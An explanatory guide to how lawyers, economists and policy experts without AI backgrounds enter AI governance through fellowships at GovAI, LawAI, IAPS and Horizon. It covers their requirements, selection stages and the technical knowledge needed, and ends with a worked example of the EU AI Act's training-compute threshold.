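# Recruiting lawyers, economists and policy experts into AI governance without prior AI experience

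## What is AI governance work, and why do its programmes recruit people from outside AI?

AI governance is the study and making of the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Examples include a legislature writing a statute on AI, a standards body defining a safety test, and a company deciding on what terms to release a model. Brundage (2024), in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, calls the same field "AI policy" and divides the work into research, implementation and engagement with outside groups. When he wrote that, he managed a policy team at OpenAI whose members had trained in law, economics, political science and philosophy as well as computer science.

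Several organisations now run paid programmes for people who want to enter AI governance, and they invite lawyers, economists, social scientists and public servants who have never worked on AI. They do this partly because of what the jobs involve.

### What the jobs involve

Policy researchers mostly read, write and comment on each other's drafts. Before Brundage became a manager, he spent much of his time studying one topic in depth and leading a single project from start to finish, typically over several months. Afterwards, he spent more of his week on meetings, internal memos and feedback on papers. GovAI, a think tank with offices in London and Washington, studies questions ranging from how strong the evidence is for a given cyber or biological risk to how AI is affecting labour markets. Its research fellows address these questions in policy memos, blog posts and academic papers, or by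 advising decision-makers directly.

In government work, other people set the schedule. *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* describes Nickelson's year in the office of a US senator who sat on the Commerce Committee. The committee held a hearing or a markup (a session for amending a bill) almost every week, and each one the senator attended required two to five days of work on a briefing memo. Staff researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, checked what the senator had said before, and summarized it all in a few pages. Then they wrote questions that a witness could answer within the senator's five minutes. In the remaining time, Nickelson drafted bills with offices of both parties and wrote oversight letters to companies. AI was one of many subjects in the portfolio, which also included broadband and privacy, and the theft of $400,000 worth of lobsters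 disrupted one day's work. Staff in executive agencies spend more time editing policy documents, coordinating with other agencies and briefing their own leadership, according to *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's description of placements that the philanthropic funder once paid for.

Lawyers in the field work out what existing law allows and what new law should contain. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a think tank that also advises governments. Its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* describes the job as turning "vague wish lists into concrete text", where a single word can change how a court reads a statute. In 2025 LawAI's director, Christoph Winter, gave legal advice to the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

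AI companies employ policy staff too. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement *Public Policy, Strategic Advisory* describes the work in unusual detail. The adviser keeps the company's position papers and talking points up to date, gets legal, research and communications staff to agree on disputed positions, and puts technical findings into language that legislators can use. The adviser also coordinates responses to sudden events within days. One product of such a team is the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which proposes that governments require frontier developers (those building the most capable models) to test for catastrophic risks and disclose the results. Anthropic asks applicants for experience explaining technical material to non-experts and considers deep knowledge of AI policy a plus.

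Very little AI governance work involves building or training models. Much of it is work that lawyers, civil servants and analysts already do on other subjects.

### Fellowships and the organisations behind them

An AI governance fellowship is a paid programme, usually about three months long, in which a newcomer does a supervised project. In a typical example, IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, fellows meet a mentor every week, work on a project such as a briefing, a legislative review or a workshop, and present it at the end.

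Employers had a practical reason to want fellowships. Remco Zwetsloot helped to hire staff in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalls applicants who knew the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. There were few programmes where they could get it. Brundage describes a related shortage, with many junior applicants who need supervision and few senior researchers able to give it. He calls this an anecdotal impression, but it would help explain the use of fellowships. A fellowship lets the host see someone's work before offering them a job, limits the time a mentor has to give, and lets the newcomer find out whether the work suits them. In some programmes an outside funder also pays the salary, so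 a government office gets an extra member of staff at little cost.

Four organisations come up repeatedly in what follows.

GovAI began at Yale University in 2016 under Allan Dafoe, when the field barely existed. The project summary for a $276,000 grant to Dafoe, in the Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, noted that the need to design institutions for advanced AI had "so far inspired very little academic work". The group moved to Oxford in 2018, the year Dafoe published *AI governance: a research agenda*, and became an independent nonprofit in 2021. (The EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the founding to 2018, but GovAI's own history includes the Yale years.) More than a hundred people a year now take part in its full-time fellowships.

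LawAI grew out of the Legal Priorities Project, which Winter and colleagues started at Harvard Law School in 2019 to find the areas where legal research would matter most. They looked at areas including pandemic preparedness and institutional design before focusing only on AI. LawAI received 9.5 times as many fellowship applications in 2025 as in 2024.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a nonpartisan think tank whose research focuses on national security and geopolitics, including export controls on AI chips.

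The Horizon Fellowship places people in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, much longer than the other three programmes. Open Philanthropy ran the first round, and all 15 finalists found placements. Zwetsloot then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service to continue the fellowship. Unlike the other programmes, Horizon's original purpose was to teach policy to people who knew AI, because Zwetsloot built it for the technologists he had been unable to hire. It has since also helped lawyers and historians enter public service, but Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints Horizon's latest call for applications, still describes competitive candidates as people with demonstrated knowledge of a technology, even if only from deep self-study.

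Zwetsloot does not think fellowships are enough. They are too small, he says, and government needs the expertise permanently on its own staff.

### Why look outside AI?

The argument for recruiting outsiders is that many questions in AI governance are questions of law, economics or procedure that happen to concern AI, so it may be quicker to teach a lawyer about AI than to teach an AI researcher administrative law. Somewhat against his wishes, Zwetsloot found at CSET that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. This is one recruiter's memory of 2019, when there was much less to learn about AI, and particular tasks provide better evidence for the argument.

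One question for lawyers is whether the president has the authority to make AI developers show the government their most capable models before release, as they would under a review system the Trump administration was considering in spring 2026. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined the statutes that might grant this authority. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934 because courts would be unlikely to accept such stretched readings. The Defense Production Act of 1950 needed closer analysis. Its Title I lets the president direct companies to prioritise contracts needed for national defence, Title III provides loans and grants for critical goods, and Title VII lets the government gather information from industry. Ball and Frazier read that last power as a means of inspecting books and records to find weak points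 in supply chains, and concluded that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly anywhere in the Act.

They did find a voluntary route. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models with developers' consent, could warn the federal cybersecurity agency. That agency's director could then release emergency funds if a "specific significant incident" seemed imminent. Someone with no legal training could easily have proposed the mandatory scheme and missed the voluntary one.

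Lawyers do not all agree on this. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum, listed the Defense Production Act among the particularly promising existing powers, though it also said that a robust oversight regime would almost certainly need new legislation. President Biden relied on the Act in a 2023 order to require testing, and President Trump rescinded that order in 2025. Machine learning expertise will not settle how far the Act extends, because that is a question of statutory interpretation.

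An economist would ask how a liability rule changes what a developer spends on safety. The obvious answer is that a company which must pay for accidents will work harder to prevent them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows why this is incomplete. In his model one provider supplies an AI system to several competing firms. Using it changes a firm's cost per unit of output to

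c = a + b / n^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained system, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* measures how sensitive costs are to safety, and β is how quickly the system learns. The second term is the cost of accidents that better training would have avoided. It shrinks as *n* grows, but each extra batch of data buys less than the one before.

The provider moves first and chooses how much to spend on safety. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, the firms choose their own safety spending, and finally they compete for customers. The provider's spending lowers costs for every firm, but the provider recovers only what it can win back in fees, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry. If a legislature makes the provider liable for accidents, the direct effect is to raise its safety spending, because it now has to pay for them. But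 liability also reduces the profits that made the spending worthwhile, and the provider may pass part of the expense on to the firms through the access fee. A legislator who considers only the direct effect will therefore expect too much from the rule.

Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancellation, and leaves out catastrophes. A more general principle from the older economics of accident law is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and that where several parties can reduce it, each should bear some liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this principle to AI systems that act on a user's behalf. For a narrow class of catastrophic accidents, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours making the developer alone liable, up to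 a limited amount, without anyone having to prove negligence (strict liability). An economist who has worked on pollution or nuclear power will recognise these arguments about incentives. Tsoy also points out that the accident curve in his equation has the same mathematical form that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002, in the economics of information security, for the risk of security breaches. He justifies it differently, using machine learning research on how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

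A former official asks which committee or ministry can act, and when. CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. Anyone who wants it to test more models therefore has to deal with the House science committee, which has jurisdiction over the institute, and the appropriations committees, which control its budget. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, says that people often underrate the appropriations committees and that implementation is in many cases a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas. On timing, Brundage remarks that a paper published in February may be less useful than the same paper in January. Somebody who has worked through a few legislative sessions is more likely to know when it is needed.

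80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, its 2026 review of the research career, lists three kinds of experience useful to people entering the field. It calls prior research experience the single most important qualification. The other two are time spent in government, a think tank or a campaign, and deep knowledge of either the technical side of AI or a related subject, such as administrative law, economic policy or biosecurity. A litigator who has practised administrative law for fifteen years but never carried out a research project would have relevant subject knowledge but lack the qualification the review ranks highest.

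According to the same review, several experts warn that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. Results take years to appear, and even when a government adopts a policy, it is usually hard to tell whether a given piece of research made any difference or whether the policy was a good one. The review's example of success, chosen in hindsight, is CSET, whose researchers were studying export controls on AI hardware in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and were ready to testify to Congress once they did. The warning applies equally to research by people from outside AI. Former officials may plausibly waste less effort because they know what their old colleagues read, but the review has no comparison that would test this.

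These sources are also less independent than they look. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. It also incubated the Horizon Fellowship and had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022. 80,000 Hours recommends the fellowships, and the fellowships recruit people it advises, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between unconnected organisations.

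### Three things a newcomer may lack

"No experience of AI" can mean at least three things, and most confusion about who can do this work comes from failing to distinguish them.

*Technical expertise* is the ability to do machine learning, hardware or security work. *Technical AI literacy* is enough understanding of how developers train, test and deploy AI systems to reason about policy, but not enough to build anything. *Familiarity with AI policy* means knowing the field's current questions, proposals, organisations and vocabulary.

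The debate over testing models before release shows how technical expertise, technical AI literacy and familiarity with AI policy differ. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos, a model Anthropic had declined to release generally, could carry out with some reliability a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Building and running such a test takes technical expertise. Someone with only technical AI literacy could not do that, but would know to ask how many attempts succeeded, what tools the testers gave the model, and whether a failure would have meant the model was incapable or just badly prompted. Someone familiar with AI policy would know that leading developers already submit models to CAISI voluntarily, that a president has tried compulsion before, and who is now proposing what.

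People have these in different combinations. A tax economist may have none of them. A machine learning engineer has the first two but may never have heard of CAISI, while a congressional aide who has followed every AI bill for three years may have only a vague idea of what training a model involves. Nickelson, a roboticist, was useful in the Senate partly because she could explain why companies spend millions protecting a neural network's weights, which to anyone else in the room were a long list of numbers. She needed literacy to explain this, but she did not need to train a network.

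People who write career advice and entry requirements seldom separate the three. In its guide to government work, 80,000 Hours groups the basics of how AI systems work with knowledge of current proposals under "subject matter expertise", while saying that nobody needs to be a frontier researcher. Brundage dislikes the word "non-technical". He sees "technical" as a messy cluster of skills that includes a sense of what current systems can do, familiarity with the jargon, mathematics, some coding and knowledge of the research literature. He expects someone starting from zero in any of these to gain a lot from learning the basics. IAPS tells applicants that it expects no technical expertise, but in the same answer says that fluency in the AI topics it works on is a key part of selection, so a lawyer without technical expertise would still need to prepare on those topics.

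## What does "no AI experience required" mean in practice?

"No AI experience required" usually means that applicants need not have held a job or done research in AI, though they usually still need to know something about it. LawAI, Horizon, IAPS and GovAI each waive one kind of knowledge and ask for another, so a strong candidate for one programme may have no chance at another.

### What each programme asks for

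Among the 2027 fellowships, LawAI's *Summer Fellowship (US)* and *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law)* are for people with legal training, while GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to almost anyone. The IAPS and Horizon fellowships are in between.

| Programme | Asks for | Waives | Teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawAI, US and EU law tracks | Legal study or comparable experience | Experience of AI research | How to apply law to AI questions |
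| Horizon Fellowship | Knowledge of a technology, including from self-study | Policy experience | How the federal government works, memo writing |
| IAPS | Good judgement, fluency in the AI topics it works on | Technical expertise, policy experience | Practical policy skills, some training on AI systems |
| GovAI, Washington | Clear reasoning and writing, some relevant expertise | Any particular degree or background | The AI policy landscape, supervised research |

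LawAI has strict requirements for legal knowledge but not for AI knowledge. Applicants to its US track need a "strong understanding of the legal principles applicable to AI regulation", but LawAI accepts formal US legal study as proof of this and gives the example of a student about to start law school.

The EU track requires some background in law and treats experience of EU law as a bonus. LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*, which answers questions about every track, gives a stricter criterion of study or work in the jurisdiction itself. For a Brazilian lawyer, the EU call is the better guide because it is expressly open to people who studied elsewhere. LawAI also describes AI research experience as desirable for this track, both in the summer call and in its *Winter Research Fellowship (EU Law)*, so a lawyer who has written about AI presumably has an edge over an equally good one who has not.

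The Legal Frontiers track is the only realistic way into LawAI for an economist or historian with no legal training. According to LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*, most successful applicants have a strong legal background, but exceptional candidates from fields such as economics, public policy, history and psychology can also get in. These candidates must explain how their research could improve law and public policy for advanced AI. Anyone who wants to do technical research must find their own qualified supervisor.

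Horizon's terms are almost the reverse of LawAI's, since its fellowship is meant for people who know a technology. Applicants can show that knowledge through coursework, a research project or policy writing as well as a job, so a tax lawyer who has studied AI seriously for a year and published something about it could compete. Horizon's virtual Career Accelerator programme may suit such people better. Horizon (2026) looks for participants with prior engagement with AI "and/or public policy", and the programme is also meant for experienced policy professionals who have only recently become interested in AI.

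IAPS's requirements are harder to pin down. It says it mainly looks for good judgement and "a strong aptitude for understanding the implications of AI". Aptitude is about what someone could learn, but IAPS also wants fluency, which depends on what they have already learned. Fluency is much easier to see in an application, and applicants can prepare for it. IAPS encourages them to read its research, which covers export controls, AI-enabled cyberattacks and ways of verifying that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. Research and writing skills are a strong plus but not essential, because one of its two tracks is practical work, such as running policy workshops or helping to assess grant applications.

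GovAI sets no specific requirements for applicants in Washington and welcomes promising undergraduates. It judges applicants on the quality of their work, relevant expertise, judgement and "team fit", or on signs that they could develop these strengths. Team fit includes a serious interest in making a career of this, so an economist who only wants an interesting three months is a poor match. For its London research fellowship, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* adds that the strongest applicants will usually have already studied, researched or worked in policy or a related area. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* is for people whose strengths lie in areas such as communications, events, operations or fundraising, and GovAI looks for excellence in whatever they already do. GovAI also runs a part-time evening programme for people who work in US policy, and does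 not require their current job to cover AI.

Established professionals moving into AI governance may find the requirements unrelated to AI harder to meet than those related to it. GovAI's Washington fellowship is full-time and in person for three months, and applicants must have the right to work in the US. A law firm partner may find it easier to spend three months of evenings reading about AI than to take three months off. However, GovAI may arrange a part-time version for government staff, think tank researchers and some other professionals already in Washington. IAPS lets fellows work remotely after two weeks in the city, and LawAI tries to help with visas.

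### What the selection stages can reveal

GovAI gets far more applicants than it can take. In its *Hiring Associate* job advertisement, GovAI asks how one might "identify the top 30 candidates from 15,000 applications", or one in 500. It does not tie those numbers to a particular programme, so they are not an acceptance rate for the Washington fellowship, which GovAI says has about 20 people in each cohort. But they help explain why the fellowship's early selection stages are short and partly automated.

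Selection for the DC Winter Fellowship 2027 began with a written application, due in July 2026. An application shows what someone has done, how they write and why they want to change fields. It tends to favour people who already know the field's debates, even when a newcomer would be the better researcher. Good prose is also weaker evidence of good thinking than it once was, since a chatbot can write fluently about a weak idea.

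Applicants who passed this screening took an automated test of abstract reasoning lasting about 20 minutes. In tests of this kind, people usually have to find the rule behind a series of shapes or symbols, so knowledge of AI should not help. That is good for a labour economist who has never worked on AI, but the score will not show whether the economist can tell an important policy question from a trivial one, or whether a lawyer would notice that a statute does not say what people assume. GovAI describes the test as a "pathway to the second round" without giving a pass mark or saying whether a strong application can make up for a weak score.

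The second round was a paid work test, a sample task that lets GovAI judge applicants by what they produce. This is probably the most informative stage for someone new to AI, because it resembles the job. A good lawyer can write a sensible memo if GovAI supplies the background material, but a task that assumes knowledge of the current proposals partly measures familiarity with AI policy. A short exercise also can't show how someone would cope with two months on a single topic. When GovAI first advertised the Washington programme, in *DC Fellowship 2025/26*, the work test took less than 30 minutes and there was no reasoning test.

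The final stage was a remote interview and reference checks. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which quickly expose someone who has memorised the vocabulary without understanding it. GovAI also wants people who are open to feedback and comfortable expressing uncertainty, and a newcomer will have plenty of chances to show both. References cover years of work, while an interview covers an hour. A former boss at the Treasury, for example, may not know whether an applicant understands AI, but will know whether they were careful and could admit a mistake.

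IAPS has three selection stages for its spring 2027 fellowship: an initial application, a written task with a short pre-recorded interview, and a live interview. The written task can show whether applicants reason well about the topics IAPS works on. The recording can show whether they can talk about those topics, but a well-rehearsed answer may pass for understanding because nobody can ask follow-up questions. The live interview tests understanding better. IAPS mentions neither a reasoning test nor references, and an applicant who has done no reading is likely to struggle at every stage. Even after selection, mentors decide whether to work with a particular fellow, so a newcomer with an unusual background needs a mentor who finds that background useful.

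LawAI lists no work test for its summer fellowships, whose applications close on 29 January 2027. Applicants fill in a form that takes 20 to 30 minutes, record answers to interview questions, and then speak to a member of the research staff for 30 to 45 minutes. LawAI uses the recorded interview to learn about the applicant's "perspective on AI development and its implications for society, law, and policy". So although LawAI doesn't require experience in AI research, it expects applicants to have a view about where AI is going, and they will need to do some reading to form one.

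Horizon uses written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. These stages suit people who learned about AI on their own, because Horizon can test what they know instead of relying on their degrees.

### How GovAI's list of fields has changed

In its 2025/26 call for Washington, GovAI listed political science, public policy, computer science, economics, history, sociology, philosophy and law as relevant disciplines. In the call for winter 2027, it dropped law, history, sociology and philosophy and added engineering, cybersecurity, biosecurity, risk management and China studies.

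GovAI made the change before the 2027 round. The call for its *Winter Fellowship 2026*, a London programme that began in January 2026, still listed law. The new fields appear in the calls for the following summer's programmes in London (GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*) and Washington (GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*).

This is no reason for a lawyer not to apply. GovAI presented neither list as complete. It introduced the old one with the word "include" and says that the relevant areas are "by no means limited to" those on the new one. Its four selection criteria for Washington are worded almost identically in both calls. It has also dropped a sentence from the Washington call saying that it expected the most promising candidates to have relevant graduate study or experience, so the written terms are now slightly looser.

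The change also doesn't seem to be a simple move towards technical people. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* named law and said that GovAI was particularly interested in hosting more researchers with "strong technical backgrounds", a preference that later calls leave out.

GovAI does not explain the new list. One difference from the old list is that history, sociology, philosophy and law are academic disciplines, while biosecurity, cybersecurity and risk management are problems that people are hired to work on. In London, GovAI also stopped inviting "established professionals new to the field of AI governance" and now invites researchers and policy professionals with track records in adjacent fields. If these changes reflect what selectors want, a lawyer who has spent years on export controls to China or on safety audits should say so at the top of the application, rather than opening with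 "I have a legal background".

### Who got in: the 2026 IAPS fellows

Entry terms specify only who may apply. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* gives some idea of who gets in, with short profiles of 10 senior fellows and 18 fellows.

The count below puts each person in one group by training. Anyone who has a law degree, or is studying for one, goes under law. Anyone whose profile uses the word "economist" goes under economics. Of those left, people go under technical fields if they have or are studying for a degree in computing, engineering, mathematics or another quantitative science, or if they currently work as an engineer or data scientist. Everyone else goes under other policy fields, including diplomats, civil servants and three philosophers.

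Earlier AI work means a job or research project on AI, separate from the IAPS fellowship. Stating an interest in AI or attending a seminar does not count.

| Training | Senior fellows | Fellows | Total | Clear earlier AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Economics | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other policy fields | 7 | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Technical fields | 1 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 28 | 24 |

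Three people could reasonably fit a different category. Randy Chang is studying mathematics and political science, Keaton Lee is an AI engineer with a public policy degree, and Jenny Wu is a data scientist with an economics degree. Moving Chang and Lee to policy and Wu to economics would leave 9 people in technical fields, 14 in other policy fields and 2 in economics.

IAPS says it expects no technical expertise, and it evidently means it. By this count, 16 of the 28 fellows had no technical training, or 19 if the three doubtful cases are counted as non-technical. But very few fellows were new to AI, and at least 13 of those 16 had already worked on it. Only one fellow's profile, Ethan Chiu's, does not mention AI, and he had worked on semiconductor supply chains and emerging technology policy. The other three fellows without clear earlier work on AI are a law student focusing on AI governance,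 a professor of public administration whose "current research" is on AI policy, and a bioengineer who had attended a seminar on aligning superintelligent AI. Five fellows had already taken part in another research programme on AI safety or governance, including one at GovAI and one at LawAI.

Nine of the ten senior fellows came from law, economics or other policy fields, compared with seven of the 18 fellows. A recent law or politics graduate would have been in a minority among the fellows, most of whom had technical training.

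These numbers don't measure how much IAPS values earlier AI work. Fellows describe themselves in the profiles and have good reason to emphasize AI. Some of the work may have taken place during the fellowship, which is why the professor's current research does not count as clear earlier work. The profiles also exclude rejected applicants. If nearly all applicants had worked on AI, IAPS could have selected a cohort like this even if it ignored such experience. The next round may look different, since IAPS plans to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027.

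Still, the senior profiles suggest how established professionals might get some AI experience without first leaving their profession. Yvette Bourcicot, a lawyer, co-wrote the US Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot, built AI tools to speed up the military's process for setting requirements. Both had worked on AI as part of their defence careers before joining a fellowship for people moving into AI policy.

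## How much technical knowledge of AI does a lawyer, economist or policy expert need?

Most of the IAPS fellows without technical training had already worked on AI. That kind of background is enough for much of AI governance, as long as the person has technical AI literacy and can get help from a technical expert. Some tasks require someone who can do the technical work, and people in the field disagree about how much of governance those tasks make up.

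### Does governance lack technical people?

People who think AI governance work requires technical knowledge can point to export controls on AI chips. The goal has support from both US parties, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop companies getting round the controls by using chips remotely through the cloud. Writing a rule that works is harder than agreeing on the goal. When the US first restricted exports in October 2022, it set a performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* uses this case to argue that policy organisations need more people who can follow machine learning research, know how chips are made and sold, or can judge the results of tests on a model.

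Policymakers also ask for things that engineers may not be able to deliver. Several governments have endorsed watermarking, which hides a detectable signal in AI-generated content. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether current methods do what policymakers want or will keep working as AI improves. Technical researchers can find this out before a government writes watermarking into law. They can also build the tools that enforcement depends on, such as tests that an outside auditor can run without access to a model's internals. *Position* (2024) compares American, European and Chinese policy documents with the state of machine learning research. It describes a similar gap between what policymakers want and what is technically possible, and a shortage of technical staff in the institutions that would have to close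 it.

A tax lawyer might see the Nvidia story as a familiar case of avoidance. Companies often arrange their affairs to fall just outside a rule's limits, and lawyers have long experience of writing rules to prevent this. But better drafting alone would not have fixed the rule, because a tax lawyer could not have said which chip specifications mattered.

In advice for readers who already have technical backgrounds, 80,000 Hours does not ask for much technical depth. It says that people with only a bachelor's degree in computer science often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington, and that political and bureaucratic skills matter just as much in policy work. It also says, without giving numbers, that there are far more open roles than qualified people. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, which often depend on values. They think many governance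 problems may need mostly non-technical solutions, such as giving the countries that AI affects a proper say in international decisions.

### Is technical assessment enough?

Two crashes during public tests of self-driving cars suggest that technical expertise alone isn't enough to govern AI. US investigators found that both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, but the human operators rarely used them or hesitated to. *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, a 2024 policy brief by Oduro and Kneese, cites these cases to argue that engineers who examine only the machine will miss the causes of many failures. "Sociotechnical" means that the people and institutions around a system help explain how it behaves. *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026), from Data & Society, the research institute that published the brief, stresses that the social part is not an afterthought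 to the technical one.

Oduro and Kneese also point to large housing audits, which researchers and community organisations ran with support from the US housing department. The audits revealed discrimination against Black buyers and tenants. Algorithms now often help to decide who gets housing, and similar audits could show whether those algorithms discriminate too. In their brief, Oduro and Kneese therefore ask federal agencies to create posts for social scientists and humanities scholars that do not also require technical expertise.

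This is a good argument against a team made up entirely of engineers but a weaker one for a team without any, because somebody had to establish that the cars' safety measures were sound before anyone could blame how people used them. Oduro and Kneese do not argue for excluding engineers, and say they do not want to devalue technical work. The specific expertise they want includes ethnography and research done jointly with affected communities, which a competition lawyer or a macroeconomist would have to learn just as an engineer would.

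Being able to explain technology to officials may not be enough. 80,000 Hours emphasizes the ability to "translate" technical topics for decision-makers. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) uses two case studies to argue that research gets into policy through meaningful relationships and not through translation alone. If this is right, a former official who is still in touch with old colleagues has one advantage over someone who explains the technology better but lacks those contacts. Two case studies can show that relationships help research reach policy, but not how often they do.

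### One person or a team?

A third view is that people with both technical and policy knowledge are the scarcest. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that bridging the two fields is one of the most useful skills in technical governance.

The best reason to want technical and policy expertise in one person is that some questions change as someone works on them. One example is how good decentralised training (training a single model on computers in many places) will get. The answer affects whether governments can control AI by watching a few large data centres. A policy team cannot simply send this question to an engineer, because deciding exactly what to ask is part of the work.

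Such people are rare, though, and many questions can be divided between technical and policy experts. The EU did this when it needed advice on general-purpose AI models, models that can do many different tasks. Its Joint Research Centre set up a pool of 15 outside experts to inform the officials applying the law. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the pool's study of how to measure the computation used in training, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) concluded that questions such as which models a rule should cover are hard to answer "from a purely scientific perspective", since the answers also depend on what the regulation is for. They left that part to the policymakers. A team can work this way only if its policymakers know enough to understand the questions left to them.

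### What employers ask for

The public evidence on hiring is thin. In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a few people who were hiring for AI governance research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. The interviewees wanted researchers to be comfortable with probability and statistics, but did not think they needed a science or engineering background. Such a background was more useful in think tanks close to government, where staff had to learn quickly about subjects like chip manufacturing.

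Some of the people Clarke spoke to thought junior researchers underrated factual knowledge of how institutions really make decisions, of relevant areas of law such as competition, privacy and product safety, and of roughly how developers train the most advanced systems. They thought junior researchers overrated knowing who was working on what in AI governance, because a new employee can pick that up easily. A lawyer or former official would already know about institutions and the law, and could learn how the systems are trained.

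Clarke's findings are three years old, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the whole field, still calls them the most comprehensive public account of what governance employers want. The review mentions newer data showing high demand for people who combine technical understanding with policy knowledge, and for experienced political operators. Nobody has published those data, and the reviewer is less certain about governance than about any other kind of work in the review. If the data are accurate, they still support hiring some people whose main skill is politics.

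The review also lists skills that governance jobs may require, including knowledge of how government works, communication, political timing, domain expertise and a combined technical and policy background, but stresses that most jobs will not need all of them. The list draws on five earlier posts and repeats one of Clarke's phrases word for word, so it should not count as independent confirmation of his interviews.

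In a much larger study, *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*, Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025) searched US job postings from 2018 to 2023 for 72 AI skills and found about 4.46 million matches. The postings came from Lightcast, a company that collects them from more than 65,000 websites. They used 58 governance terms, such as compliance, risk management and oversight, to identify 367,439 of the matches (about 8%) as involving governance. They used another 30 terms to identify 388,107 postings involving AI ethics, and 114,913 postings were in both groups.

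To find out which skills were distinctive, they calculated a location quotient:

LQ = (k / n) / (P / N)

Here *k* is the number of governance postings that list a skill, *n* is the number of governance postings, *P* is the number of postings of any kind that list the skill, and *N* is the number of all postings. If 4% of governance postings list a skill and 1% of all postings do, the quotient (*k*/*n*)/(*P*/*N*) is 4.

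Employers asked for less science, research and technical skill in governance postings than in ethics postings, and for more project management. Legal, regulatory, data, communication and leadership skills were also prominent in governance postings. Financial specialists had the highest share of governance postings in 2023, followed by a group that included financial risk specialists, statisticians and data scientists. Ethics and governance skills appeared in around 6% of AI postings in 2018 and around 10% in 2023.

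This suggests that companies want many governance staff whose strengths are legal or managerial. It does not show that these staff need no knowledge of AI, because Wiese and colleagues included only postings that already asked for an AI skill. Many of the jobs are probably very different from the work at GovAI or LawAI. Wiese and colleagues could not fully separate bank risk analysts who spend part of the week on AI from people who write AI legislation.

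### A worked example: the EU's compute threshold

One rule in the EU's AI Act helps show what each profession contributes. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps a computer performs). The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The threshold is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026.

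The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a simple way to estimate training compute for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

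| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |

Anyone who can use a calculator can get this far. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses the line at about 111 billion parameters.

**The lawyer** would notice that the rule is a presumption, so a developer can try to disprove it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer of the larger model must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. This can happen before training begins, because developers plan their computing in advance. The developer may then argue that the model is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting benchmark results, but pointing to the model's safeguards will not remove it from the category. The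 developer bears the burden of proof, and its obligations continue while the Commission decides.

The smaller model is not necessarily exempt either, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other criteria. A model that a company uses only internally may be covered too (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The lawyer would also know that the Commission's method for counting compute is only guidance, and that the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

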